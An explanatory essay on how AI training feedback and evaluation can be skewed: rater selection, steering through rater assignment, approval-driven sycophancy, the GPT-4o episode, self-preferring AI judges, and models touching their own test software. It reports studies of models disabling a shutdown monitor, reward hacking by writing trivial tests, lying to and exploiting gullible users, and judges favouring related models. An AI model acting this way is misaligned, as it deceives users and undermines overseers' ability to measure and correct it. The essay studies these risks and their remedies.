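The theory describes a learner that foresees how its actions will affect its goal and takes that into account. A language model in training need not do this, and may have no plan beyond its current task. Carroll and colleagues point out that a model can't learn a form of influence that takes more steps than the training reward covers. So reinforcement within single conversations does not by itself give a model a reason to influence who will rate it next month.

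Within a task, however, ordinary training can produce something close to rigging without any such foresight. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had a language model write tests for a programming problem and then write code that had to pass them. The reward depended on whether the tests were correct, but not on whether they were thorough. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. Its measured score rose while the quality of its code, judged by better tests, stayed low.

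One alternative is to reward each step immediately, using the overseer's estimate of how useful that step will be later. Writing easy tests then earns the model no reward when its code later passes them, and models trained this way wrote better code. But the model can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step. Short horizons also leave some incentives to influence people. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks immediately and loses readers' trust later.

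A model that understands its situation could also act to avoid changes to its goals, and Hudson cites research suggesting that some current models do. Hudson gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and warned them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. The models disabled the monitor 73% of the time when the instructions mentioned that they could, but 1% of the time when the instructions instead gave them the version of the goal that accepts correction. The prompts spelled out the goal and the threat, so the result shows that models can act on such an incentive, not that training creates it. The models still tried to cheat about 90% of the time with either goal, but with the second goal they almost always left the monitor able to catch them.

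## Who supplies the human feedback

A language model in training normally has no influence over who rates its answers. Its developer and the developer's contractors choose the raters, in several steps that outsiders rarely see. When a developer trains on reactions from users of a released product, users partly determine who gives feedback, because it comes only from people who keep using the product and choose to react.

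### From recruitment to a trained scorer

The quality of paid raters' judgments depends partly on how managers select, train, test and pay them, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*.

An AI system already does some of the recruiting. The firm micro1, which finds people for AI-training and other remote work, uses an AI agent called Zara to interview applicants by video. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, put the number of interviews at roughly 32,000 to 91,000 a week in 2026. They studied how well Zara conducts interviews, not whom it recommends, so their data can't show whether Zara favours any type of rater.

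The study shows how much a change of raters can matter. Two human reviewers who scored the same batches of Zara's interviews differed by 0.79 standard deviations, nearly twice the gap between author-suggested and editor-chosen reviewers at *PLOS ONE*. When the stricter reviewer joined in May, Zara's raw scores levelled off. Zhang and Esposito adjusted for the reviewers and found that the scores rose by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August. Someone who looked only at the raw scores could have concluded that Zara had stopped improving.

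Meta has published an unusually full account of the later steps. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch, Meta trained new versions partly on users' conversations with earlier ones. Software removed conversations that raised privacy or safety concerns, dropped near-duplicates and adjusted the mixture, for example by limiting each character to 3% of the conversations. This limit gave fans of the most popular characters less influence than their numbers would have given them. Trained raters then picked the more engaging of two replies. Meta discarded pairs that differed too much in length or number of emoji and trained the main reward model on the rest. Users' reactions played a smaller part because Meta found them noisy.

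Seven of the eight versions that Meta tested after the launch clearly increased engagement. In the live test of the other version, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The reward model had scored that version's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations with Meta's own testers and contractors. Training had fitted one sample of conversations too closely, and Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

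| Step | Who or what decides | What the decision affects |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Developer, contractor or AI interviewer | Who can become a rater |
| Testing and pay | Contractor's managers | Who keeps getting work |
| Sampling of conversations | Developer's engineers and software | Whose conversations the raters see |
| Task assignment | Manager or scheduling software | Which rater judges which answer |
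| Filtering of judgments | Developer's engineers | Which judgments enter the training data |
| Reactions in the product | Users | Whose approval the developer can record |
| Weighting | Developer | How much users' approval counts against raters' judgments |

Task assignment is especially hard for outsiders to check. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the datasets available for analysis often lack detailed records of who received which task and don't reliably identify the raters.

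### Steering a model with honest feedback

Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) show in *Feedback Gerrymandering* that whoever assigns raters to items, whom they call the *collector*, can steer a model without altering any judgments. The name compares this to redrawing electoral districts, which can change a result without changing anyone's vote. Only the collector steers the model in this setting, since the raters answer truthfully and the AI system learns from their answers in the usual way.

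In one example, an organisation wants safety judgments on two AI responses, one about health and one about politics. Past judgments suggest that Alice is more likely than Bob to call a health response unsafe, and less likely to call a political one unsafe. Suppose the probabilities are 80% for Alice and 40% for Bob on health, and 30% for Alice and 70% for Bob on politics. If Alice judges politics and Bob judges health, the expected number of unsafe verdicts is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. If they swap, it is 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. Either way, each person judges one response and each response has one judge. If Alice and Bob belong to the same demographic group, the demographic counts also stay the same.

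With many raters and items, a collector who wants higher scores chooses the assignment that maximises

Σ m(i, p) × ŷ(i, p).

Here m(i, p) is 1 if rater i judges item p and 0 otherwise, and ŷ(i, p) is the judgment that the collector predicts. A collector who wants lower scores minimises the same sum. Either way, the collector must keep every rater's workload, the number of raters per item and any demographic quotas unchanged. To predict a judgment, the collector starts with how people in general would judge the item, then adjusts for how far the rater's past judgments of similar items differed from the general prediction.

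Because workloads are fixed, a rater who is harsh about everything adds the same amount to the sum wherever they are assigned, so the collector gains nothing from that harshness. The collector needs raters who are harsh about different things, whereas a company shopping for an auditor can look for a lenient one.

Liu and colleagues tested the rule on two existing datasets in which many people had judged the same items. They pretended that each person had time to judge only a few items, let a simulated collector choose which ones, and trained a model on those judgments. For comparison, they trained models on random assignments that met the same constraints.

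The first dataset, DICES, records whether people consider a chatbot's responses safe. In one split, 104 people judged three responses each. The model flagged 15.64% of new responses as unsafe after random assignment and 72.37% after the collector pushed scores up. In a second split of the same size, the figures were 0% and 5.02%. Liu and colleagues then compared the collector's models with those from six more random assignments, and ran two more tests on a larger release of the data.

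| Test on DICES | Raters | Judgments per rater | Change in unsafe flags (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First split | 104 | 3 | +63.1 | 48.5 to 76.7 |
| Second split | 104 | 3 | +5.0 | 0.05 to 12.7 |
| Larger release, fewer items | 144 | 3 | +8.9 | 5.0 to 13.1 |
| Larger release, more items | 144 | 9 | +6.1 | −2.6 to 14.1 |

The first split is the exception. The last test is too uncertain to show any effect. Against the original two random assignments, the collector seemed to have lowered the number of flags by 5.5 points, and the sign of the estimate changed mainly because the six new random assignments produced different models. Models trained on different random assignments in that test disagreed with each other on 13% of decisions, so chance alone moved the results about as much as the collector did. Another language model, Mistral 7B, shifted by 37 points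 in the first split and 2.4 in the second.

The second dataset, 48 people's ratings of how hazardous short road videos looked, gave smaller but steadier results. With three raters per video, pushing upwards raised the model's average rating by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale, and pushing downwards lowered it by 3.5. The share of videos that the model flagged as highly hazardous rose by 12.5 percentage points with the upward push and fell by 9.5 with the downward push. An accuracy check could easily have missed the downward push, because it made the model's squared error only about 1% larger than with random assignment. The upward push increased the error by 16%.

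To steer the model, the collector has to know how each person rated particular videos in the past. When Liu and colleagues took the differences between each person's past ratings and the general prediction and assigned them to the wrong videos, the gap between the upward and downward models fell from 7.0 points to about zero. With 16 past ratings per person instead of 288, the gap was 2.3 points. An organisation could therefore limit steering by withholding individual rating histories from whoever schedules the work, though this would make it harder to match raters to subjects they know.

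Another remedy is to reserve half of the assignments for a public rule that ignores people's judgments and let the collector choose the rest. On the videos, this cut the gap between the upward and downward models from 7.0 to 2.8 points for one type of image model and from 9.0 to 3.5 for another, without reducing the number of ratings. Both gaps shrank by about 61%. The reduction exceeds half probably because the reserved assignments use up places, which restricts the collector's remaining choices. Liu and colleagues also tried fixing how many items of each kind a rater must judge. This narrowed the gap by 1.5 to 2 points on the videos but did not clearly help on the chatbot data.

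They also prove that honest assignment can, in principle, reverse a majority. Suppose 27 people each rank three options, and if everyone compared every pair, the same ranking would win each comparison by 15 to 12. The organisation asks each person about only one pair, so each pair gets nine answers. For a suitable set of rankings, a collector who knows them can make each comparison go either 7 to 2 for the majority view or 6 to 3 against it, in any combination, by choosing whom to ask about which pair. Narrow majorities are the easiest to reverse, but the collector can overturn a single comparison with only five dissenters out of 27, since five are a majority of nine.

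Liu and colleagues used recorded judgments and a simulated collector, and report no case of an organisation doing this. Such a case would be hard to find if nobody kept the assignment records.

### Users who leave and users who react

A product can change who supplies its feedback without anyone choosing the raters. Suppose half of a chatbot's users like flattery and approve of 80% of its flattering replies, while the other half dislike it and approve of 40%. The overall approval rate is 60%. If half of the second group stops using the chatbot, the rate rises to 67%, although nobody has changed their mind and the replies are the same.

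*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), is an early account of how a learning system might come to exploit this. A news recommender that predicts clicks can become more accurate by predicting better or by ending up with more predictable users. They found that the training algorithm affects whether a system pursues the second option. In simple tests, learners trained in the ordinary way to optimise immediate results almost never did. Adding *population-based training*, which runs many copies of a learner and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, often changed this. Copies that had improved their own future conditions tended to survive.

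They then simulated a news service. Users who liked the top article became more likely to return, and all users grew more interested in whatever the service showed them. The audience usually shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the audience faster. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence, solved the problem in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. Because Krueger and colleagues built the audience changes into the simulation, they showed that a training method can speed up these changes, but not how often this happens in real services.

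In a real product, the users who give feedback can be a small and unusual group. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when users of Meta's AI assistant would mark a reply with a heart. Users did so for about one message in a thousand, and the hearts clustered in areas such as bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, so the signal hardly reflected the assistant's other users.

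Han and colleagues then gave predicted hearts some weight in training, alongside helpfulness and safety, and tested the resulting models on live users. A small weight increased hearts by 9.7% and lowered helpfulness scores by 4%, while a larger one increased hearts by 28% and lowered helpfulness scores by 16%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model also gave lower scores to some justified refusals, because users rarely give hearts to refusals. Users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the assistant a week or two later. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that users who approve are more likely to stay and give more feedback.

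### Models that treat susceptible users differently

Users often approve of replies that agree with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt signals it. Training can turn raters' mild preference for such replies into a strong tendency in the model. In the standard method, the ideal trained model gives each reply with a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β), where r is the reward model's score and β sets how strongly training penalises departures from the original model. Suppose 20% of the original model's replies are sycophantic and raters prefer them 62% of the time, which corresponds to a score half a point higher. If β is 0.25, training raises their share to 65%. With indifferent raters it would stay at 20%, so a slight difference in who does the rating can greatly change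 the model.

The effect can also differ from user to user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on approval from users simulated by other language models. The conversations covered personal problems, travel and other bookings, risky decisions and politics. In each round, the users gave a thumbs up or down, the researchers trained the model on those ratings, and the new version was tested with the users again. The original model, Llama 3 8B, had safety training and mostly behaved well. Within a few rounds, it was telling users that failed bookings had succeeded and encouraging those tempted by drugs or violence to give in.

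At first, harmful replies could win approval from every simulated user. Williams and colleagues then changed the conversations about personal problems so that only some users were *gameable* in this way. The background notes described those users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving the others sensible advice. The pattern also appeared when the notes did not call anyone gullible. Being rare did not protect the gameable users, because a model that can tell the groups apart gains approval from the 2% without losing any from the 98%.

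Tests of average behaviour would probably miss such a model. When 2% of users were gameable, it matched the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Williams and colleagues added safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, which improved test scores but barely reduced the harm. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and began talking users out of booking.

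The model in these experiments adapted to its existing raters, using clues about how they would respond, but did not choose them. Paid raters are harder to exploit this way because a model usually knows nothing about them unless they are also the ones chatting with it. The study's main weakness is that it used no real users. Williams and colleagues reply that the result requires only a small minority of people to give exploitable feedback.

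Later studies of real people support parts of this account. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (November 2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which AI advisers had a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose an inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. Sharma and colleagues found real conversations with Anthropic's Claude in which users' beliefs, values or actions drifted away from reality, and users tended to rate those conversations favourably. These findings show that people can approve of influence that harms them, but not that training on approval teaches a deployed model to seek out susceptible people.

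### GPT-4o

OpenAI has described the part that user ratings played in one deployed case, GPT-4o. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

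In training, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, OpenAI also tested the updated model with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI documents the new signal, the test and the decision to release, but it infers that the ratings helped cause the flattery. The company "believes" that several changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI's account includes no comparison of versions with and without each change. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company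 said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI promised to give its testers' impressions more weight and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release. It also proposed an early testing phase for users who opt in. Volunteers could catch problems sooner, but people who ask to test a product may well like it more than the average user does.

In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. It reversed the decision within 24 hours after many requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow, likely for good* (2026) adds that the model returned only for paying subscribers, and that some people had grown attached to it. OpenAI (2026) attributed the return to "a subset of Plus and Pro users" who needed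 time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. It wrote that their feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

By January 2026 only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, and OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT on 13 February. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users protested again, partly because they found its replacement cold. Business and education customers could keep GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

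The campaign gave extra influence to people who liked the model enough to ask for it back, and OpenAI acknowledges that their tastes affected later models. It is less clear why they were so attached to it. The update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 was available for only a few days, so it can't explain much of the attachment. Training on approval may have made GPT-4o likeable enough that people defended it, but they may also have wanted a warmer style or a tool that suited their creative work.

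### Whether any system chooses its raters

There is no evidence that a deployed AI system has deliberately chosen its raters. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI chose the reward signal and the test, and users decided for themselves whether to campaign.

The closest behaviour in a live product is influencing when users give ratings. Users of Meta's assistant often give a heart to a friendly farewell. In the model that Han and colleagues trained most heavily on predicted hearts, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. The model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still typing. It had learned to create the moment when people tend to approve, which required no planning.

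An AI system may also make its existing overseers less careful. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who supervise AI agents approve so many requests that they stop reading them closely, and that they lose skills they no longer practise. If developers train on those approvals, the next system learns from weaker oversight. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence for the separate steps but present the full feedback loop only as a possibility.

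Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that prolonged stress could similarly shift the preferences of paid raters. If raters share working conditions, their judgments could shift in the same direction, and averaging over more of them would not remove the bias. A company could test this hypothesis by recording each rater's workload, breaks and earlier tasks, which the available datasets usually leave out.

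## AI models as judges of related models

Developers now leave much of the judging to evaluator models, which researchers often call *judges*. The judge is frequently the model being judged or another from the same developer. This would be an obvious conflict of interest for a person, but a model gains nothing from a good verdict, so researchers have had to measure whether it judges itself or related models more leniently.

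### How a developer sets up a judge

The developer picks a model as the judge and writes a prompt that describes the task, lists the criteria and tells the judge whether to score each answer, choose the better of two or rank several. The developer decides what else the judge sees, such as a reference answer or a record of the steps an AI agent took. The developer then validates the judge by comparing its verdicts with people's on a sample of cases.

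Small changes to an AI judge's set-up can change its verdicts a great deal. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of three products that write up doctors' consultations. Changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

Validation can also overstate how well a judge detects unsafe outputs. Abou Mrad and colleagues give a hypothetical example of 100 medical notes, five of them unsafe. A judge that passes all five and wrongly flags five safe notes agrees with clinicians on 90 notes but catches none of the unsafe ones. In a study of software that advises on treating children, the judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale, but when the prompt asked for a pass or a fail, they passed 89 to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

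A model can influence the evaluation of its own work in three ways. It can be the judge or belong to the same model family as the judge. It can share training data with the judge because one of them learned from text the other wrote. Or it can write and repair the software that runs the test. The developer normally arranges all of this.

### Measuring self-preference

This research began with *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then asked each model to judge its own summaries and those written by other models and by people. The models tended to favour their own summaries, although human annotators thought the summaries were about equally good. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others' 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise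 their own writing better, the models' preference for it rose roughly in proportion.

However, a model that rates its own answers highly may be right. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly this can distort measurements of bias. The study used four families of freely downloadable models, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. A judge from each family compared every pairing of the families' answers to 194 requests, in both orders, which gave 9,312 verdicts. The obvious test of bias, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, mostly measured how strong each family's answers were. By that test the Qwen judge, whose family gave the strongest answers, looked strongly biased, by 16 percentage points, while the Yi judge, whose family gave the weakest, did not look biased at all.

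Awuni and colleagues write the support that judge j gives to family c as

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b(c) + γ(j, c),

where b(c) is the general strength of the family's answers and γ(j, c) is the extra support from that particular judge. With four families, the obvious test gives 4/3 × (b + γ) for a judge's own family, which mixes strength with bias. Comparing different judges on the same family's answers gives 4/3 × γ, and the strength drops out. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% of the available support, which looks even-handed, but the other judges gave them only 42.1%. On the corrected measure every judge favoured its own family, by between 3.4 and 8.4 points. The median gap between neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval, a well-known leaderboard, was about 1.1 points in the snapshot they used.

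In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with newer models. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that practising doctors had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written them. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did, where the largest possible difference was seven places. The places in the table follow from the study's average ranks and win rates.

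| Model | Average place it gave its own answers | Average place the others gave them | Gap, adjusted for order of presentation | Its own score minus the others' (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 | +0.64 |
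| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

The gap between a model's ranking of its own answers and the other judges' ranking is hard to compare across models. The other judges already ranked Claude Opus 5's answers second on average, so it could raise them by only about one place, and it raised them by nearly that much. Scores can also show the opposite of ranks. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers more harshly than the other judges did but still ranked them near the top, presumably because it scored every model harshly. In a second test, on simulated consultations with patients, the average gap was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

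### Bias or good judgment

Holding the answer fixed removes differences in quality, but it treats the other judges' average as the truth. Suppose a model has learned that a medical answer should cite its sources. It will cite sources in its own answers and rank any answer that does so highly, whoever wrote it. It would then look biased towards itself even though it applies one standard consistently, and that standard might be a good one. The studies of author-suggested reviewers had the same problem. Physicians had not finished checking the answers in Ansari and colleagues' study, so the study can't yet show which judges were right.

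Some apparent self-preference is ordinary error. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge that can't solve a problem may choose its own wrong answer, but might just as easily have chosen another model's wrong answer. They estimate that accounting for this confound could reduce measurement error by 89.6%.

Human verdicts are a better check. Two of the annotators that Awuni and colleagues recruited agreed on the better answer, or on a tie, in 266 of 400 comparisons. Accounting for the human verdicts barely changed the family effect, but the annotators disagreed often enough that they could have missed small differences in quality.

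Familiarity explains part of the effect. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to each judge, word fragment by word fragment. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it as other text, and controlling for this reduced the family effect by 61%. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal and colleagues, 2026) found that familiarity doesn't explain all of the bias. It used a ratio where 1 means no self-preference. For the answers most predictable to the judges, the ratio was still 1.48 on programming problems, though only 1.03 on health questions. On programming, it reached 1.88 for answers that the judge recognised as its own. Having judges use written yes-or-no criteria did not remove the bias.

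*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) also found some self-preference in every model it tested as a judge of image descriptions, though relatively little in GPT-4o.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model that learned from it, which Li, Sun and colleagues call *preference leakage* in a 2025 paper of that name. Developers often train a smaller "student" model on answers written by a stronger "teacher" because this costs less than hiring people to write them. If the teacher later judges the student, it is judging answers that imitate its own.

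Li and colleagues trained student models on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3, then had those three teachers judge the students' answers. For each pair of teachers, they compared a student's win rate under its own teacher with its average win rate under both. For example, a student that wins 62% of the time under its own teacher and 38% under the other has an average of 50%, and 62% is 24% higher than that. The average excess was about this large for GPT-4o and Gemini with one type of student. It was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so teachers don't always favour their own students. The excess was below 10% when the judge was another model in the teacher's family. The judges were poor at recognising their students' answers, so the favouritism doesn't seem to depend on recognising them.

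When a model is trained on data that other models wrote, it is hard for outsiders to find an unrelated judge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists synthetic data generated by other models among the training material. Unless a developer names the models that generated such data, outsiders can't tell which judges to avoid.

### Anthropic's tests of Claude

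Anthropic often has Claude models review records of other Claude models' behaviour, and its safety assessments depend partly on these reviews. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 warns that a reviewer might collude, intentionally or not, with a model it recognises as itself or as a related model.

To test whether its models judge Claude's work more leniently, Anthropic asked them to score records of an AI agent at work. In some records the agent did something unacceptable, such as escalating its own permissions or misleading a user. Anthropic told each model either that Claude had produced the record or that another company's AI had, and compared the scores. A smaller model that was not being tested had actually produced all the records. Claude Opus 4.7 was more lenient when it believed the work was Claude's, by up to 0.4 points out of 10. Opus 4.8 showed no measurable bias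 in any of four versions of the test.

Anthropic had run a self-preference test for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. An outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card, *Section 4b*, reports a bias below 0.2 points for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed more bias, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell in between.

These effects are small, but the test measures only how the reviewer responds to the name "Claude". Anthropic used another model's work so that the reviewer could not recognise its own. In Ansari and colleagues' study, names made little difference and most of the bias was present without them. A reviewer could therefore pass Anthropic's test and still favour the way a related model reasons and writes. Opus 4.7, the model with the measurable bias, was one of the judges Anthropic used to assess Opus 4.8.

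### Claude Opus 4.6 and its own tests

A model that works on test software can affect the test results without acting as a judge. When a test crashes or marks an answer wrong, someone has to decide whether the fault lies in the answer or the test. A model that made a mistake in the answer may sincerely conclude that the test is broken and change it so that the answer passes.

Anthropic disclosed in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that its staff had used the model extensively to debug the infrastructure for its own evaluation, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company warned that "a misaligned model could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities", and that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

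Anthropic thought the risk was not significant in this case for two reasons. It believed that models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular, because the model may have worked on some of the tests used to look for those goals. Both reasons concern deliberate sabotage, so neither rules out an unintentional error that the model makes both in its answers and in the test.

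*Claude Opus 4.6* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected the critics' replies. Peter Wildeford credited Anthropic with publishing more than most companies would, but wrote that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight" and called for independent evaluators with real authority. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh did not expect Opus 4.6 to be dangerous, but objected that Anthropic was assessing its own work when rigour and outside evaluation should be increasing. He also warned against punishing only the most open company. Mowshowitz thought the release was probably acceptable, but no longer trusted the same procedures to reveal a reason to stop a more dangerous model. He added that OpenAI had done the same with GPT-5.3-Codex.

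None of the critics pointed to an evaluation result that the model had distorted. Anthropic did not describe any comparison that would have shown whether the model had distorted any results. For example, people could have rebuilt part of the test software without the model and run it again.

Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.6 system card that its evaluation process increasingly relies on its own models, so such loops will probably become more common. The company was monitoring the risk and developing ways to reduce it.

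### Bringing in other judges

Using a judge from another developer prevents a model from ranking its own work and can change the result considerably. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study of a prompt meant to make medical AI less overconfident. The prompt cut unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to one judge, but by 13.1 according to a judge from another family. It also cut correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model, which neither figure reflected.

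A mixed panel reduces the effect of self-preference but does not remove it. In Ansari and colleagues' panel of eight, GPT-5.6 Sol's preference for its own answers improved its average place by 2.94 ÷ 8, or about 0.37, which was enough to put it fourth overall. Sol would have come fifth, behind Claude Sonnet 5, if models' votes on their own answers had been excluded. An organiser can easily exclude these votes. The mix of model families on a panel also affects results. Awuni and colleagues found that changing it altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a balanced panel.

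Neither remedy helps with errors that judges from different developers share. In the study of software for treating children, panels of models agreed with physicians no better than the best single judge did, and the judges agreed more with one another than with the physicians.

AI judges are likely to share errors for several reasons. Developers train on much of the same public text, and some train on text from one another's models. Raters at different companies may reward the same superficial qualities, and length is probably one of them. In Ansari and colleagues' data, answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after allowing for which model wrote them. Judges can also miss the same things. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that eight judge designs did little better than chance at telling a complete medical note from one with a fact removed. If a panel works from a single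 list of criteria or a single reference answer, any mistake in it affects every verdict.

Averaging several judges' scores reduces error less when the judges share errors. If five judges make independent errors of equal size, averaging their scores reduces the typical error to 45% of a single judge's. If half of the error variance is common to all five, averaging reduces the error only to 77%, and adding more judges cannot reduce it below 71%.

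### Hiding the author

Concealing who wrote an answer takes little effort and prevents bias that comes only from a name. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labeling an answer as the judge's own or another's can bias verdicts in both directions. The result for Opus 4.7 shows that the name "Claude" alone can have an effect.

But even when names are hidden, the writing can be a clue to who wrote it. Ansari and colleagues had the eight models rank answers to 200 of the questions again, this time showing which model wrote each answer. Self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, so hiding the names had not reduced the bias. Some judges may have corrected for a bias they knew they might have once they saw the names, although this can't be determined from the study.

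### Checking what the judge passed

People usually review only the cases a judge flags, so if the judge is lenient towards a related model, they don't see the failures it let through. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that people also review a random sample of unflagged cases. Where disagreements between judges trigger a review, they also recommend adding a random sample of agreements, because all the judges may have made the same error.

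Random review of unflagged cases can reveal errors that every model shares, which adding more models can't do reliably. The main difficulty is the amount of reading required. If 5% of unflagged cases contain a failure, a reviewer needs to read about 60 at random to have a 95% chance of finding one. If 1% do, the reviewer needs to read about 300, and if 0.1% do, about 3,000. Random review is therefore practical for estimating the rate of common errors, but much less practical for catching the rare, dangerous behaviour that safety evaluators most want to find.

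Reviewers also need to form their opinion before they see the judge's. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists reading mammograms. Reviewers can also disagree with each other. Three urologists who applied the same guidelines to 124 consultations reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. The auditor's measured accuracy therefore depended on which urologist's judgments it was compared with.

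## Assigning overseers by lot and paying them from a common pool

If a random draw assigns the overseer, the overseen party can't pick a lenient one or drop a strict one. It also can't use the fee to reward its own overseer if the money comes from a *common pool*, a fund that pays all the overseers. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of both measures on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

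### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. When the experiment began, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The state's High Court, which created the system, had added safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate from the regulator every two years and could lose it for inaccurate reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row.

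These safeguards did not produce honest audits. Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average (about $500) for an audit, although proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably inventing some of their readings. The three-year limit kept an auditor from staying with one plant, but a reputation for leniency could still bring the auditor work at others.

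The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed this kind of audit. For 2009 and 2010 they changed four things at a randomly chosen half of the plants:

- A random draw decided which auditor the plant had to use.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, which the researchers had funded.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Such an independent repeat of an overseer's measurement is a *back-check*.
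- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took unannounced readings at some of the plants that still chose their own auditors. About 56% of those readings met the legal limits, but the auditors had reported that about 85% did. They had falsely reported compliance for 29% of all readings.

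| Result late in the second year | Plants that chose their auditors | Plants with assigned auditors |
|---|---|---|
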